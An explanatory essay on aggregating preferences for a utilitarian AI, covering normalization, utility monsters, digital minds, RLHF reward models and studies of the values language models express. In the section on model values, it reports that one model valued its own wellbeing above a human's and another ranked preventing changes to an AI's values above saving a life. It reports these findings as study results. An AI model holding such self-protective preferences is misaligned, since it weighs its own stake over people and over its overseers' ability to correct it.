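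The answer is only partial because there may be several suitable units. In this example, the machine can spare only one person a pinprick.

| To avoid a pinprick | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Longest acceptable wait | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Highest acceptable price | $2 | $1 |

Sparing Bob does more good if good is measured in minutes, but sparing Alice does more if it is measured in dollars. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that any such unit measures what people feel, and they accept that choosing between units requires further economic or ethical reasons.

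Caradonna and Raines also show that measuring everyone's utility in money doesn't guarantee a common unit. In their example, a government can raise the same revenue from three households by taxing either of two goods. If the unit is a fixed percentage increase in everything a household consumes, the households' losses total 0.65 under the first tax and 0.88 under the second, so the first is better. Economists often convert utilities into money at a fixed set of prices instead, which gives total losses of 1.55 and 1.31 and makes the second tax better. Caradonna and Raines call this second calculation incoherent because no single unit fits all three households' monetary figures.

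Harsanyi used risk as evidence of how strongly people want things. If someone risked his life to escape a government that barred him from university, he must value education very highly. But this only measures how much he values education relative to his own life. To compare how much he and someone else value education, the machine has to assume that both people value their own lives equally, which may be false if one of them is in despair.

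### Giving everyone's preferences the same spread

Designers can also rescale each person's utilities to the same range. The best-known method gives everyone's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Adding up these rescaled utilities is called relative utilitarianism, a name that *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) credits to the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens.

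Another method gives everyone's numbers the same standard deviation, which measures how widely a person's numbers spread around their average. The two methods can lead to different choices.

| Option | First person | Second person | Sum with equal ranges | Sum with equal standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | **2.35** |
| B | 0.05 | 1 | **1.05** | 2.12 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
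| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both people's numbers already run from 0 to 1, so if the machine requires equal ranges, it adds the numbers as they are and chooses option B. If it requires equal standard deviations instead, it divides each person's numbers by their standard deviation, which is about 0.43 for the first person and 0.5 for the second. The first person's 1 becomes about 2.35 and the second person's becomes 2, so the machine chooses option A, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

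Amartya Sen thought such rules were arbitrary. He pointed out that designers could just as well set each person's worst option to 0 and make that person's utilities add up to 1. In this example, that would favour option A by 0.95 to 0.55.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* disagrees that the choice of rule is arbitrary and judges the rules by whether they give everyone an "equal say". The paper is mainly about how to weigh rival moral theories, but it holds that its arguments also apply to people. Someone who rates every option the same has no influence on the decision, so the paper measures a person's influence by how far her ratings are from being all the same. Each person's ratings can be plotted as a point in a space with one dimension for each option. Using the ordinary straight-line distance in that space gives the rule that everyone's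 ratings should have the same standard deviation, while using only the largest difference in any one dimension gives the rule that they should have the same range.

The paper's other argument, based on voting, compares how much each person would expect to gain from a slightly larger vote without knowing what anyone else will want. This gain is the same for everyone only when the standard deviations are equal. The paper also argues that equal ranges give too much influence to people who divide all options into two extreme groups, as the second person does. These are good reasons to prefer equal standard deviations if the aim is equal influence, but they don't show that influence should be equal when one person has much more at stake.

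*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* distinguishes three reasons for scaling everyone's utilities to the same range or standard deviation. Designers might believe that this reflects how people's utilities really compare. They might think that no true comparison exists and want a practical substitute. Or they might accept that some people have stronger preferences but think it unfair to give those people more influence. In the last case, the scaling rule is an ethical choice, and the option with the highest scaled total may not do people the most good.

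Scaling people's utilities also requires deciding which options to include. Suppose a machine rescales for each decision and has to choose between giving Alice a lollipop and saving Bob's leg. Each person's better option counts as 1, so the machine is indifferent. Rescaling each time can also make it prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

When each person's ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and then added up, an option that nobody would choose can determine the result. Suppose Alice rates film X at 10 and film Y at 8, while Bob rates X at 2 and Y at 10. If these are the only films, they tie. If there is also a third film that both rate at 0, Y wins by 1.8 to 1.2. But if Alice rates the third film at 7 and Bob rates it at −50, X wins by 1.87 to 1.33. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow recognized this weakness in 1951.

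The machine could avoid these problems by scaling each person's utilities once, over every option they might ever face. Saving Bob's leg would then count for far more than giving Alice a lollipop. The designers would need to list all those options and say how likely each one is to equalise the standard deviations.

*Quantifying Inefficiency* also describes a rule by Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber (2021) that treats a little extra money as equally valuable to everyone at the poverty line, without using the spread of people's preferences. The rule has a clear moral purpose, but it assumes that people at the poverty line gain equally from a dollar even when their needs differ.

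Scaling is also useful in practice because, as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* points out, it stops people from outweighing others by reporting enormous utilities. People may still gain from smaller lies. In the example with four options, the first person could report 0 for option B instead of 0.05. With equal ranges, options A, B and C would then tie at 1, and a random draw would give her favourite one time in three.

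Some people also refuse to put a finite number on what they value. Baum's example is one person who thinks nobody may pollute excessively and another who thinks nobody may restrict how people drive. A machine might measure both views as infinitely strong. Giving everyone's utilities the same range would let the machine add these views up, but only by treating each as something its holder would trade away.

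### Whether intrinsic worth avoids the problem

Moore's theory still requires comparisons between people, even though it applies one standard to everyone. If Alice and Bob are in exactly the same state of mind as they listen to a symphony, that state has the same worth in both of them. But their emotions are part of the state, so the machine has to determine whether Alice's emotion is as strong as Bob's. It also has to compare their pains, since Moore counted intense pain as a great evil.

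The single standard must also cover different goods. Suppose the machine can give Alice a symphony concert or Bob an evening with a friend. If its designers rate the concert at 40 and the evening at 60, it gives Bob the evening, but reversing the ratings would send Alice to the concert instead. Moore thought affection was the greater good but did not say how much greater.

A preference utilitarian machine can learn from Alice's own choices how much she values a symphony compared with an evening with a friend, but it has no way to compare her utilities with Bob's. A machine that followed Moore would have no evidence of how much a symphony is worth compared with a friendship, although it could compare identical states in different people. Designers would have to choose fewer numbers for this machine, perhaps one for each kind of good instead of one for each person, but it is much less clear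 how anyone could find a mistake in them.

### The utility monster

Even with a perfect common scale, adding up utilities might give results that few people would accept. In 1974 Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gets far more pleasure from resources than anyone else. A machine that maximised the sum of utilities would keep giving other people's resources to the monster as long as it gained more than they lost.

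How much the monster gets depends on how quickly its gains diminish. If utility is the logarithm of a person's resources and the monster's utilities are 1,000 times larger than normal, the machine gives it 1,000 times as much as anyone else. That is half of everything in a village with 1,000 other people, but in a world of eight billion it makes almost no difference to the others. A single monster is therefore dangerous only if its gains diminish slowly or the factor multiplying its utilities is very large compared with the population.

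Russell thinks the reply that utility monsters don't exist probably fails, because all humans are in a sense utility monsters relative to rats and bacteria. He says this is why public policy gives so little attention to what rats want. That explanation may assume people are more impartial than they are, since many spend a lot on a pet rat and poison the ones in the cellar, although both animals presumably feel about the same.

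If people may put their own interests before a rat's because people feel more than rats do, then a being that felt much more than people could put its interests before theirs. Designers could avoid this by giving every being the same range of utility, but then a rat would count for as much as a person.

Russell also mentions the response "Tough luck!", which means assuming that everyone has the same scale even if they don't. This limits a human utility monster to one person's share, but it also denies extra help to someone who really suffers twice as much as others from the same illness. That may be acceptable among people, because the differences are probably modest and anyone could claim to be unusually sensitive. Assuming a common scale is less reasonable across species, where the differences may be enormous.

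A machine that counted mental states of intrinsic worth would face its own version of the utility monster, a connoisseur who appreciated beauty so fully that each concert did more good in her mind than in a thousand ordinary minds. Giving everyone the same range would not solve this problem on Moore's view, because he thought some states of mind really are much better than others.

### Animals and digital minds

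Baum uses the legal term "standing" for the question of whose values an AI takes into account. He argues that designers can't leave this question to the AI, because its answer would depend on whom it consulted first. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

He points out that robots already manage livestock in some places. If they learned their values only from humans, they could continue the abuse of animals on factory farms, or make it worse by replacing farmhands who felt some sympathy. If they also learned from the animals, they might find kinder methods with little downside for people. But where human and animal interests conflicted, they might conclude that the animals should be freed.

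Cows can't answer questionnaires, but researchers can observe their behaviour and scan their brains. Baum thinks designers would need sweeping assumptions to interpret the results, because researchers don't know what it is like to be a cow. The similarity postulate helps somewhat with mammals, whose nerves and reactions to injury resemble those of humans, but much less with insects.

Uncertainty makes the choice of unit matter again. Suppose a machine assigns a 50% chance that an injury hurts a pig as much as it hurts a human, and a 50% chance that it hurts the pig only 1% as much. The machine can spare either one human or ten pigs from the injury.

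| Unit | Expected value of sparing ten pigs | Expected value of sparing one human | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human's pain | 5.05 | 1 | Pigs |
| One pig's pain | 10 | 50.5 | Human |

The machine assigns the same probabilities in both rows. With a human's pain as the unit, each pig's pain has an expected value of 0.505. With a pig's pain as the unit, the human's pain has an expected value of 50.5, the average of 1 and 100. To settle the choice, the designers have to decide which pain to hold fixed, as well as assign probabilities to the different scales.

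Digital minds, meaning AI systems or other software with experiences, could be utility monsters in a way that no known animal is. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom used the term "super-beneficiaries" for beings that would get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Nobody knows whether software can feel anything, and Harsanyi's similarity postulate gives little guidance because it relies on people being alike. A chatbot may talk like a person because its developers trained it on human writing, not because it has similar feelings. Russell similarly points out that a humanoid automaton could make all of Alice's choices without having any experiences.

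Baum thinks it may be possible to learn an AI's ethical views from its source code. But even if designers could find a number there that represented how strongly the AI wanted something, they would still need to know how that strength compared with a human's desire. Designers could also change the number, so a company might gain influence over a shared utilitarian AI by building minds that intensely wanted the company to prosper.

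Copying makes the problem harder, because an AI can have as many copies as there are computers to run them. If a billion digital minds each had a utility scale 1,000 times larger than a human's, a machine that divided resources by the logarithmic rule would give them more than 99%, leaving the rest for eight billion people. With equal scales, the digital minds would get about 11%, but their owners could increase that share by making more copies.

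Baum sees a serious objection to excluding such minds simply because they would outnumber people, and compares excluding them to the disenfranchisement of the black majority in South Africa under apartheid. But including them could give them control of the outcome. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposes not building any AIs that would deserve standing, which would avoid the conflict but might mean giving up some of the most capable systems.

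Russell's machine would treat digital minds as it treats animals, giving them weight only as far as people cared about them. This protects humans from being outnumbered or outweighed. But if digital minds could suffer and most people did not believe it, the machine would give their suffering almost no weight, even if the machine had better evidence than people did.

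## What present AI systems add up

No company has built an AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. But any developer that trains a chatbot on people's judgements has to combine the preferences of people who disagree. The usual method resembles adding up utilities but does not always give the same answer.

### Many people's choices, one score

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human annotators compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developers pool these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a single score. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty that keeps it close to its earlier behaviour.

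The annotators' preferences are used in place of everyone else's. Annotators judge answers to questions that other people asked, and their choices show their manifest preferences, not the true preferences that Harsanyi wanted to count.

Most developers fit the reward model with a logistic choice rule, under which someone who prefers answer A to answer B by *d* units chooses A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−d). That probability is 50% for someone who is indifferent, 88% for a preference of 2 units, and 98% for a preference of 4 units. The developers look for the scores that best predict all the choices, as though one person had made them.

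Suppose 60% of users prefer A by 2 units and 40% prefer B by 4. B's average utility is 0.4 higher than A's (0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2). But A wins 88% of comparisons in the larger group and 2% in the smaller one, or about 54% overall. The reward model fitted to these comparisons therefore scores A about 0.14 higher than B.

Stronger feelings in the minority would barely change this. If the 40% preferred B by 40 units, B's average advantage would rise from 0.4 to 14.8, but A would still win about 53% of comparisons, because someone who already chooses B nearly every time cannot show that she cares even more. If everyone's preferences were ten times weaker than in the original example, A would win only 49% of comparisons and B would get the higher score. The method follows average utility fairly well when people choose almost at random, and becomes more like a vote as their choices become more consistent.

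*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a small lead in the scores can produce a large difference in the model's behaviour. If the original model gives A and B equally often, and the developers adjust it gently, it will give A 54% of the time. If they multiply the scores by 20 first, it will give A 95% of the time, and the people who care most will get B, the answer they want, only 5% of the time.

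Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) describe this as a hidden weighting in *The Sign Estimator*. They prove that, under some assumptions about the questions, the standard method gives more weight to people whose choices are unpredictable. A standard measure of unpredictability is the probability of choosing A times the probability of choosing B, which in the example is about 0.105 for people in the larger group and 0.018 for those in the smaller one. On questions like this, people who care twice as much would each get about a sixth of the weight that the others get.

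The logistic rule infers how strongly a person prefers an option from how consistently they choose it. A careful annotator who slightly prefers A may choose it as reliably as a careless one who badly wants it, and the rule would then treat their preferences as equally strong. So even a method that recovered the average exactly would not solve the problem of comparing different people's utilities.

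### Ways to repair the score

Aouad and colleagues propose ignoring the size of each majority. The standard method is fitted to match the percentage of people who chose each answer, and disagreement distorts those percentages. Their "sign estimator" is fitted only to give the higher score to whichever answer most people chose. They prove that this ranks answers by average utility if people's disagreement is symmetric, meaning that strong feelings on one side of the average balance equally strong feelings on the other. The example with A and B is not symmetric, because a minority has much stronger feelings than the majority, and the sign estimator would also choose A.

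In a test of the method, the language model GPT-4o-mini played 200 people, using each person's answers to a long survey, and judged 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. The error was the angle between the fitted scores and the true average utility, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation. The sign estimator reduced the error from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked wrongly from about 12% to 8%. The simulated people did not meet the symmetry condition exactly, so the method can tolerate some departure from it. But a single model played all 200 people, and real people may disagree in ways it did not reproduce.

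Halpern and colleagues explain that, with enough data and no limits on the scores, the standard method ranks answers like a Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is its average chance of beating another randomly chosen answer. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate.

It also makes the result depend on which other answers are on the list. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and the developers add a slightly worse copy of B that everyone ranks just below B.

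| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against the copy of B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | **70%** |
| Copy of B | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

B now scores higher than A, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to answers with many near-copies. Developers would then have to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

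A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, which it does using features they share with answers people have judged. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Luise Ge and colleagues that this can lead the model to score answer A below answer B even when every annotator prefers A. This violates the Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem, so such a model is not maximising any sum that gives every annotator a positive weight.

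No fitting method can fully solve the problem, because different populations can produce the same pooled choices. A would also win 54% of comparisons if every user preferred it by 0.14 units, but then A would have the higher average utility, whereas in the original example B does.

One remedy is to collect more information from each person. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the different types of people in a population. Other researchers have people choose the best of three answers, or record how long they take to decide. Collecting more information seems more promising than finding a better way to fit the same data, though using response times raises the problem of comparing people again, since some people are slower than others.

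Another approach, called Nash learning, doesn't use scores. It trains a model whose answers people would choose at least half the time over those of any other model. Among methods that use one comparison per person, it guarantees the smallest worst-case loss of average utility. But it would still choose A in the example, because A wins most comparisons.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) first estimate each person's preferences separately. They then measure how much better or worse off each person would be than if the model chose between answers at random. Designers can maximise the average of this measure, or maximise it while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. The table applies this approach to the example.

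| Rule | How often the model gives B | Each person in the 60% | Each person in the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the average | 100% | −1 | +2 | +0.20 |
| Nobody loses more than 0.5 | 75% | −0.5 | +1 | +0.10 |
| Nobody loses anything | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard training | 46% | +0.07 | −0.14 | −0.01 |

Standard training does slightly worse here than tossing a coin. The floors protect the larger group but reduce the average. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that maximising with floors is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their floor. To guarantee that nobody loses more than 0.5, the machine has to give each person in the larger group a third more weight than each person in the smaller one.

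If a machine answers only one question, a floor of zero means it can do no better than choose at random. A real chatbot answers many questions, so someone who loses on one can gain on another. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their rules to real people's choices about kidney patients, donated food, chatbot answers and trolley problems, in which someone must decide who dies in an unavoidable accident. In the chatbot data, from 2,387 people, both standard training and maximising the average left some people worse off than random answers would have. Floors prevented this, but higher floors lowered the average more.

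Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people. A floor gives people with unusual preferences nearly a veto, which is easier to defend when a machine allocates kidneys than when it chooses a chatbot's tone. The floor may also matter less for kidneys, because people in the kidney and food data mostly agreed on what mattered and differed in how strongly they felt about it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider how people can gain influence over a machine that maximises a sum by exaggerating their preferences. People gain nothing by lying if the machine instead picks a person at random for each question and follows that person's choice, but this could badly hurt a minority with strong feelings. In the four datasets, random choice lost only a limited share of the best possible average, because the preferences did not conflict in this extreme way.

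### Averaging judgements about heart transplants

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) adds up preferences more explicitly. Most earlier studies of organ allocation asked people which of two patients should come first. This one asked which of two sets of results for the whole American system was better. One set might have more years of life gained per heart, and the other more transplants for disadvantaged patients.

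Each participant answered about 40 such questions. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much weight each person gave to six goals, scaled each person's weights to add up to 1, and averaged them across 26 people. They then trained a computer program to allocate hearts according to the averaged weights and tested it in a simulation based on real patients and donors from April to December 2019.

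| Goal | Average weight | Current US policy | Trained program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival of patients still waiting | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| Transplants within a year of listing | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Transplants for patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| Transplants for patients from disadvantaged areas | 0.09 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
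| Miles travelled per heart (fewer is better) | 0.04 | 610 | 731 |

The program achieved 95% of the score that a planner who knew the future could have reached, compared with 66% for current policy. This comparison depends little on how the researchers averaged people's weights, because the program did better than current policy on every goal except distance. The weights matter more in the comparison with a simpler program that only maximises years of life gained. The simpler program reached 92%, gaining slightly more years of life but giving fewer transplants to disadvantaged and hard-to-match patients.

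Scaling the weights hides any difference in how much each participant cares. The 26 participants came from academic communities, and Zilberstein and colleagues asked them how the system should treat patients, not what they wanted for themselves. The result averages their opinions about fairness and efficiency, whereas a utilitarian AI would add up what each outcome was worth to the people it affected.

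### The values that language models show

A trained chatbot may also rank outcomes in ways its developers never chose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from 500 descriptions of possible states of the world. They fitted a utility to each outcome and found that larger models chose more consistently. The largest models showed circular preferences (X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X) less than 1% of the time.

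*Utility Engineering* also calculates how many lives in one country a model would exchange for a life in another. The researchers asked about saving different numbers of people in each country, and fitted the utility of saving *N* people with the formula *a* ln(*N*) + *b*. If two countries have an *a* of 1 but one has a *b* that is 2.3 higher, one life there is worth about ten in the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

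These exchange rates are far from utilitarian, because a utilitarian AI would value equal gains equally wherever people lived. The formula also departs from adding up lives. If it described how a model chooses between gambles, the model would be indifferent between saving 10 people for certain and tossing a coin to save either 1 or 100, because ln(10) is halfway between ln(1) and ln(100). An AI that added up lives would toss the coin, which saves 50.5 people on average.

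However, the exchange rates depend heavily on how researchers ask. GPT-4o originally had to choose one of two options, but when Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) allowed it to give a neutral answer, it consistently valued lives equally whatever the nationality. In an online discussion, *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, a commenter quotes Mazeika as saying that exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before they answer. The original figures are therefore a poor guide to what a model would do if it had time to think about a real decision.

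Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a model's task also affects how it values outcomes. They asked five models to choose between outcomes with no task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. For example, models always valued saving a life well above receiving a little money. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest, and the price of a life in money nearly doubled.

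In some cases the order changed too. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. When it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or had no task, it did so for none of them. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that asking without a task is just another setting and does not reveal the model's real values.

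It is also unclear how much these rankings guide what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the test with seven newer models and correctly predicted 94% of choices that had not been used to fit the utilities. But knowing a model's preferences did not provide a reliable way to motivate it. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), models gave almost identical accounts of their values but often behaved differently.

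*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends using such tests to diagnose a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function. This seems right, because consistent answers to one kind of question help find biases but do not show that a model is maximising anything across everything it does.

Developers who dislike the values they find in a model can try to replace them. Mazeika and colleagues simulated an assembly of citizens based on US census data, collected its preferences and retrained a model to match them. The model became less politically biased, including on questions that had not come up in training. This method replaces the model's ranking with a combined ranking from simulated people, so the designers still have to decide how to combine preferences that conflict.

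### Tests of flourishing and economic value

Developers also choose which results to measure. In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of the tasks. By December 2025 OpenAI had reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

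GDPval comes closest to counting wealth, because OpenAI picked occupations partly by their total earnings. It excludes unpaid work, such as looking after one's own parents. But the score is the share of comparisons a model wins or ties, not the monetary value of its work, so a model could raise its score without adding much wealth in Posner's sense.

The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the technology company Gloo introduced in 2025, is closer to an objective list of goods. It scores chatbots' answers to 1,229 questions on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, financial stability, and faith. None of the 28 models in the first round scored above 72 out of 100, and they tended to do worst on faith, character and meaning.

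The benchmark combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the seventh root. This penalises uneven results. With three dimensions, for example, scores of 90, 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 63 but a geometric mean of 43, while three scores of 60 give 60 either way. A model therefore cannot make up for terrible relationship advice with excellent financial advice as easily as it could if the scores were added.

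Other language models grade what a chatbot says, not whether anyone's life goes better afterwards. Because faith is one of the seven dimensions, a chatbot can lose marks for answers that suit a user with no interest in religion. The dimensions do not include beauty, which Moore ranked among the highest goods. A company could do well on this test without coming any closer to maximising mental states of intrinsic worth.

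### A robot that people would buy

Even if designers could measure everyone's utility perfectly, they would still have trouble selling a robot that served everyone equally. Nobody would buy Russell's robot Robbie if he left Harriet to make her own dinner while he helped strangers in Somalia. Russell suggests that the robot should have some loyalty to Harriet, but it is hard to produce that loyalty by changing how much her utility counts in the sum.

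Suppose an hour of Robbie's time is worth 1 unit to Harriet and 50 to a stranger in Somalia. Robbie will stay with Harriet only if her utility counts more than 50 times as much as the stranger's. But with that weight, he would also take something worth 40 units from a stranger to give Harriet 1 unit. Most buyers probably want a robot that helps them first and does not harm anyone else. That requires distinguishing between harming people and failing to help them, which a sum of utilities does not do.

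AI companies make this distinction in the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec tells its models to follow a chain of command, with OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. A model should consider OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity when it interprets these instructions, but it should not act just to benefit humanity unless someone asks it to. Under these rules, Robbie makes dinner, but he refuses if Harriet asks him to help her seriously harm someone.

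Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives the model more room for judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to help the people it works for and to care about others its actions affect. When a request could cause harm, Claude should consider how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect and whether they have consented. Anthropic also lists values to weigh, including privacy, autonomy, fairness and individual wellbeing, but gives them no numerical weights.

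One part of the constitution comes close to adding up utilities. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the best response to all of them. Suppose a million people ask the same question, and 999,999 of them would each gain 1 unit from an answer, but one would use it to do 5 million units of harm. Claude should refuse, even though nearly everyone had a good reason to ask.

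Neither company uses total utility as its general rule. Anthropic rules out a few actions whatever their benefits, such as helping to make biological weapons. It also asks Claude to treat ethics as an open subject instead of assuming that one theory is correct. A utilitarian could accept most of this as a sensible way to limit the damage from a machine's mistakes. Serving paying users before people in greater need is harder to defend on utilitarian grounds, except by arguing, as Russell does, that nobody would otherwise build the machines.

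Surveys about driverless cars support his point about buyers. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported six online surveys of Americans. In one, 76% of participants thought it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people preferred to ride in cars that would protect them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the typical participant rated their likelihood of buying a driverless car at 59 if the government did not regulate how cars make this choice, and at 21 if it required cars to sacrifice their passengers to save more lives.

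The participants were imagining an unusual crash, not buying a car, so these numbers are a weak guide to actual sales. They are better evidence that the same person can approve of a rule for everyone and still want an exception for themselves. That conflict complicates the utilitarian case for cars that follow such a rule. If driverless cars prevent many ordinary accidents, a rule that puts people off buying them could cause more deaths than it prevents. A utilitarian regulator might then allow cars that protect their passengers.

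People may distrust a utilitarian machine even when it doesn't require them to sacrifice anything. Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) ran four studies in which 2,604 participants judged moral advice from humans and AI systems. Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones, and trusted both less when the advice was utilitarian. They also expected AI to make utilitarian decisions. Even when they agreed with an AI's decision, they expected to disagree with the AI more often in future than with a human. A company selling an openly utilitarian AI might therefore face distrust even from customers who had no complaint about what it had done so far.
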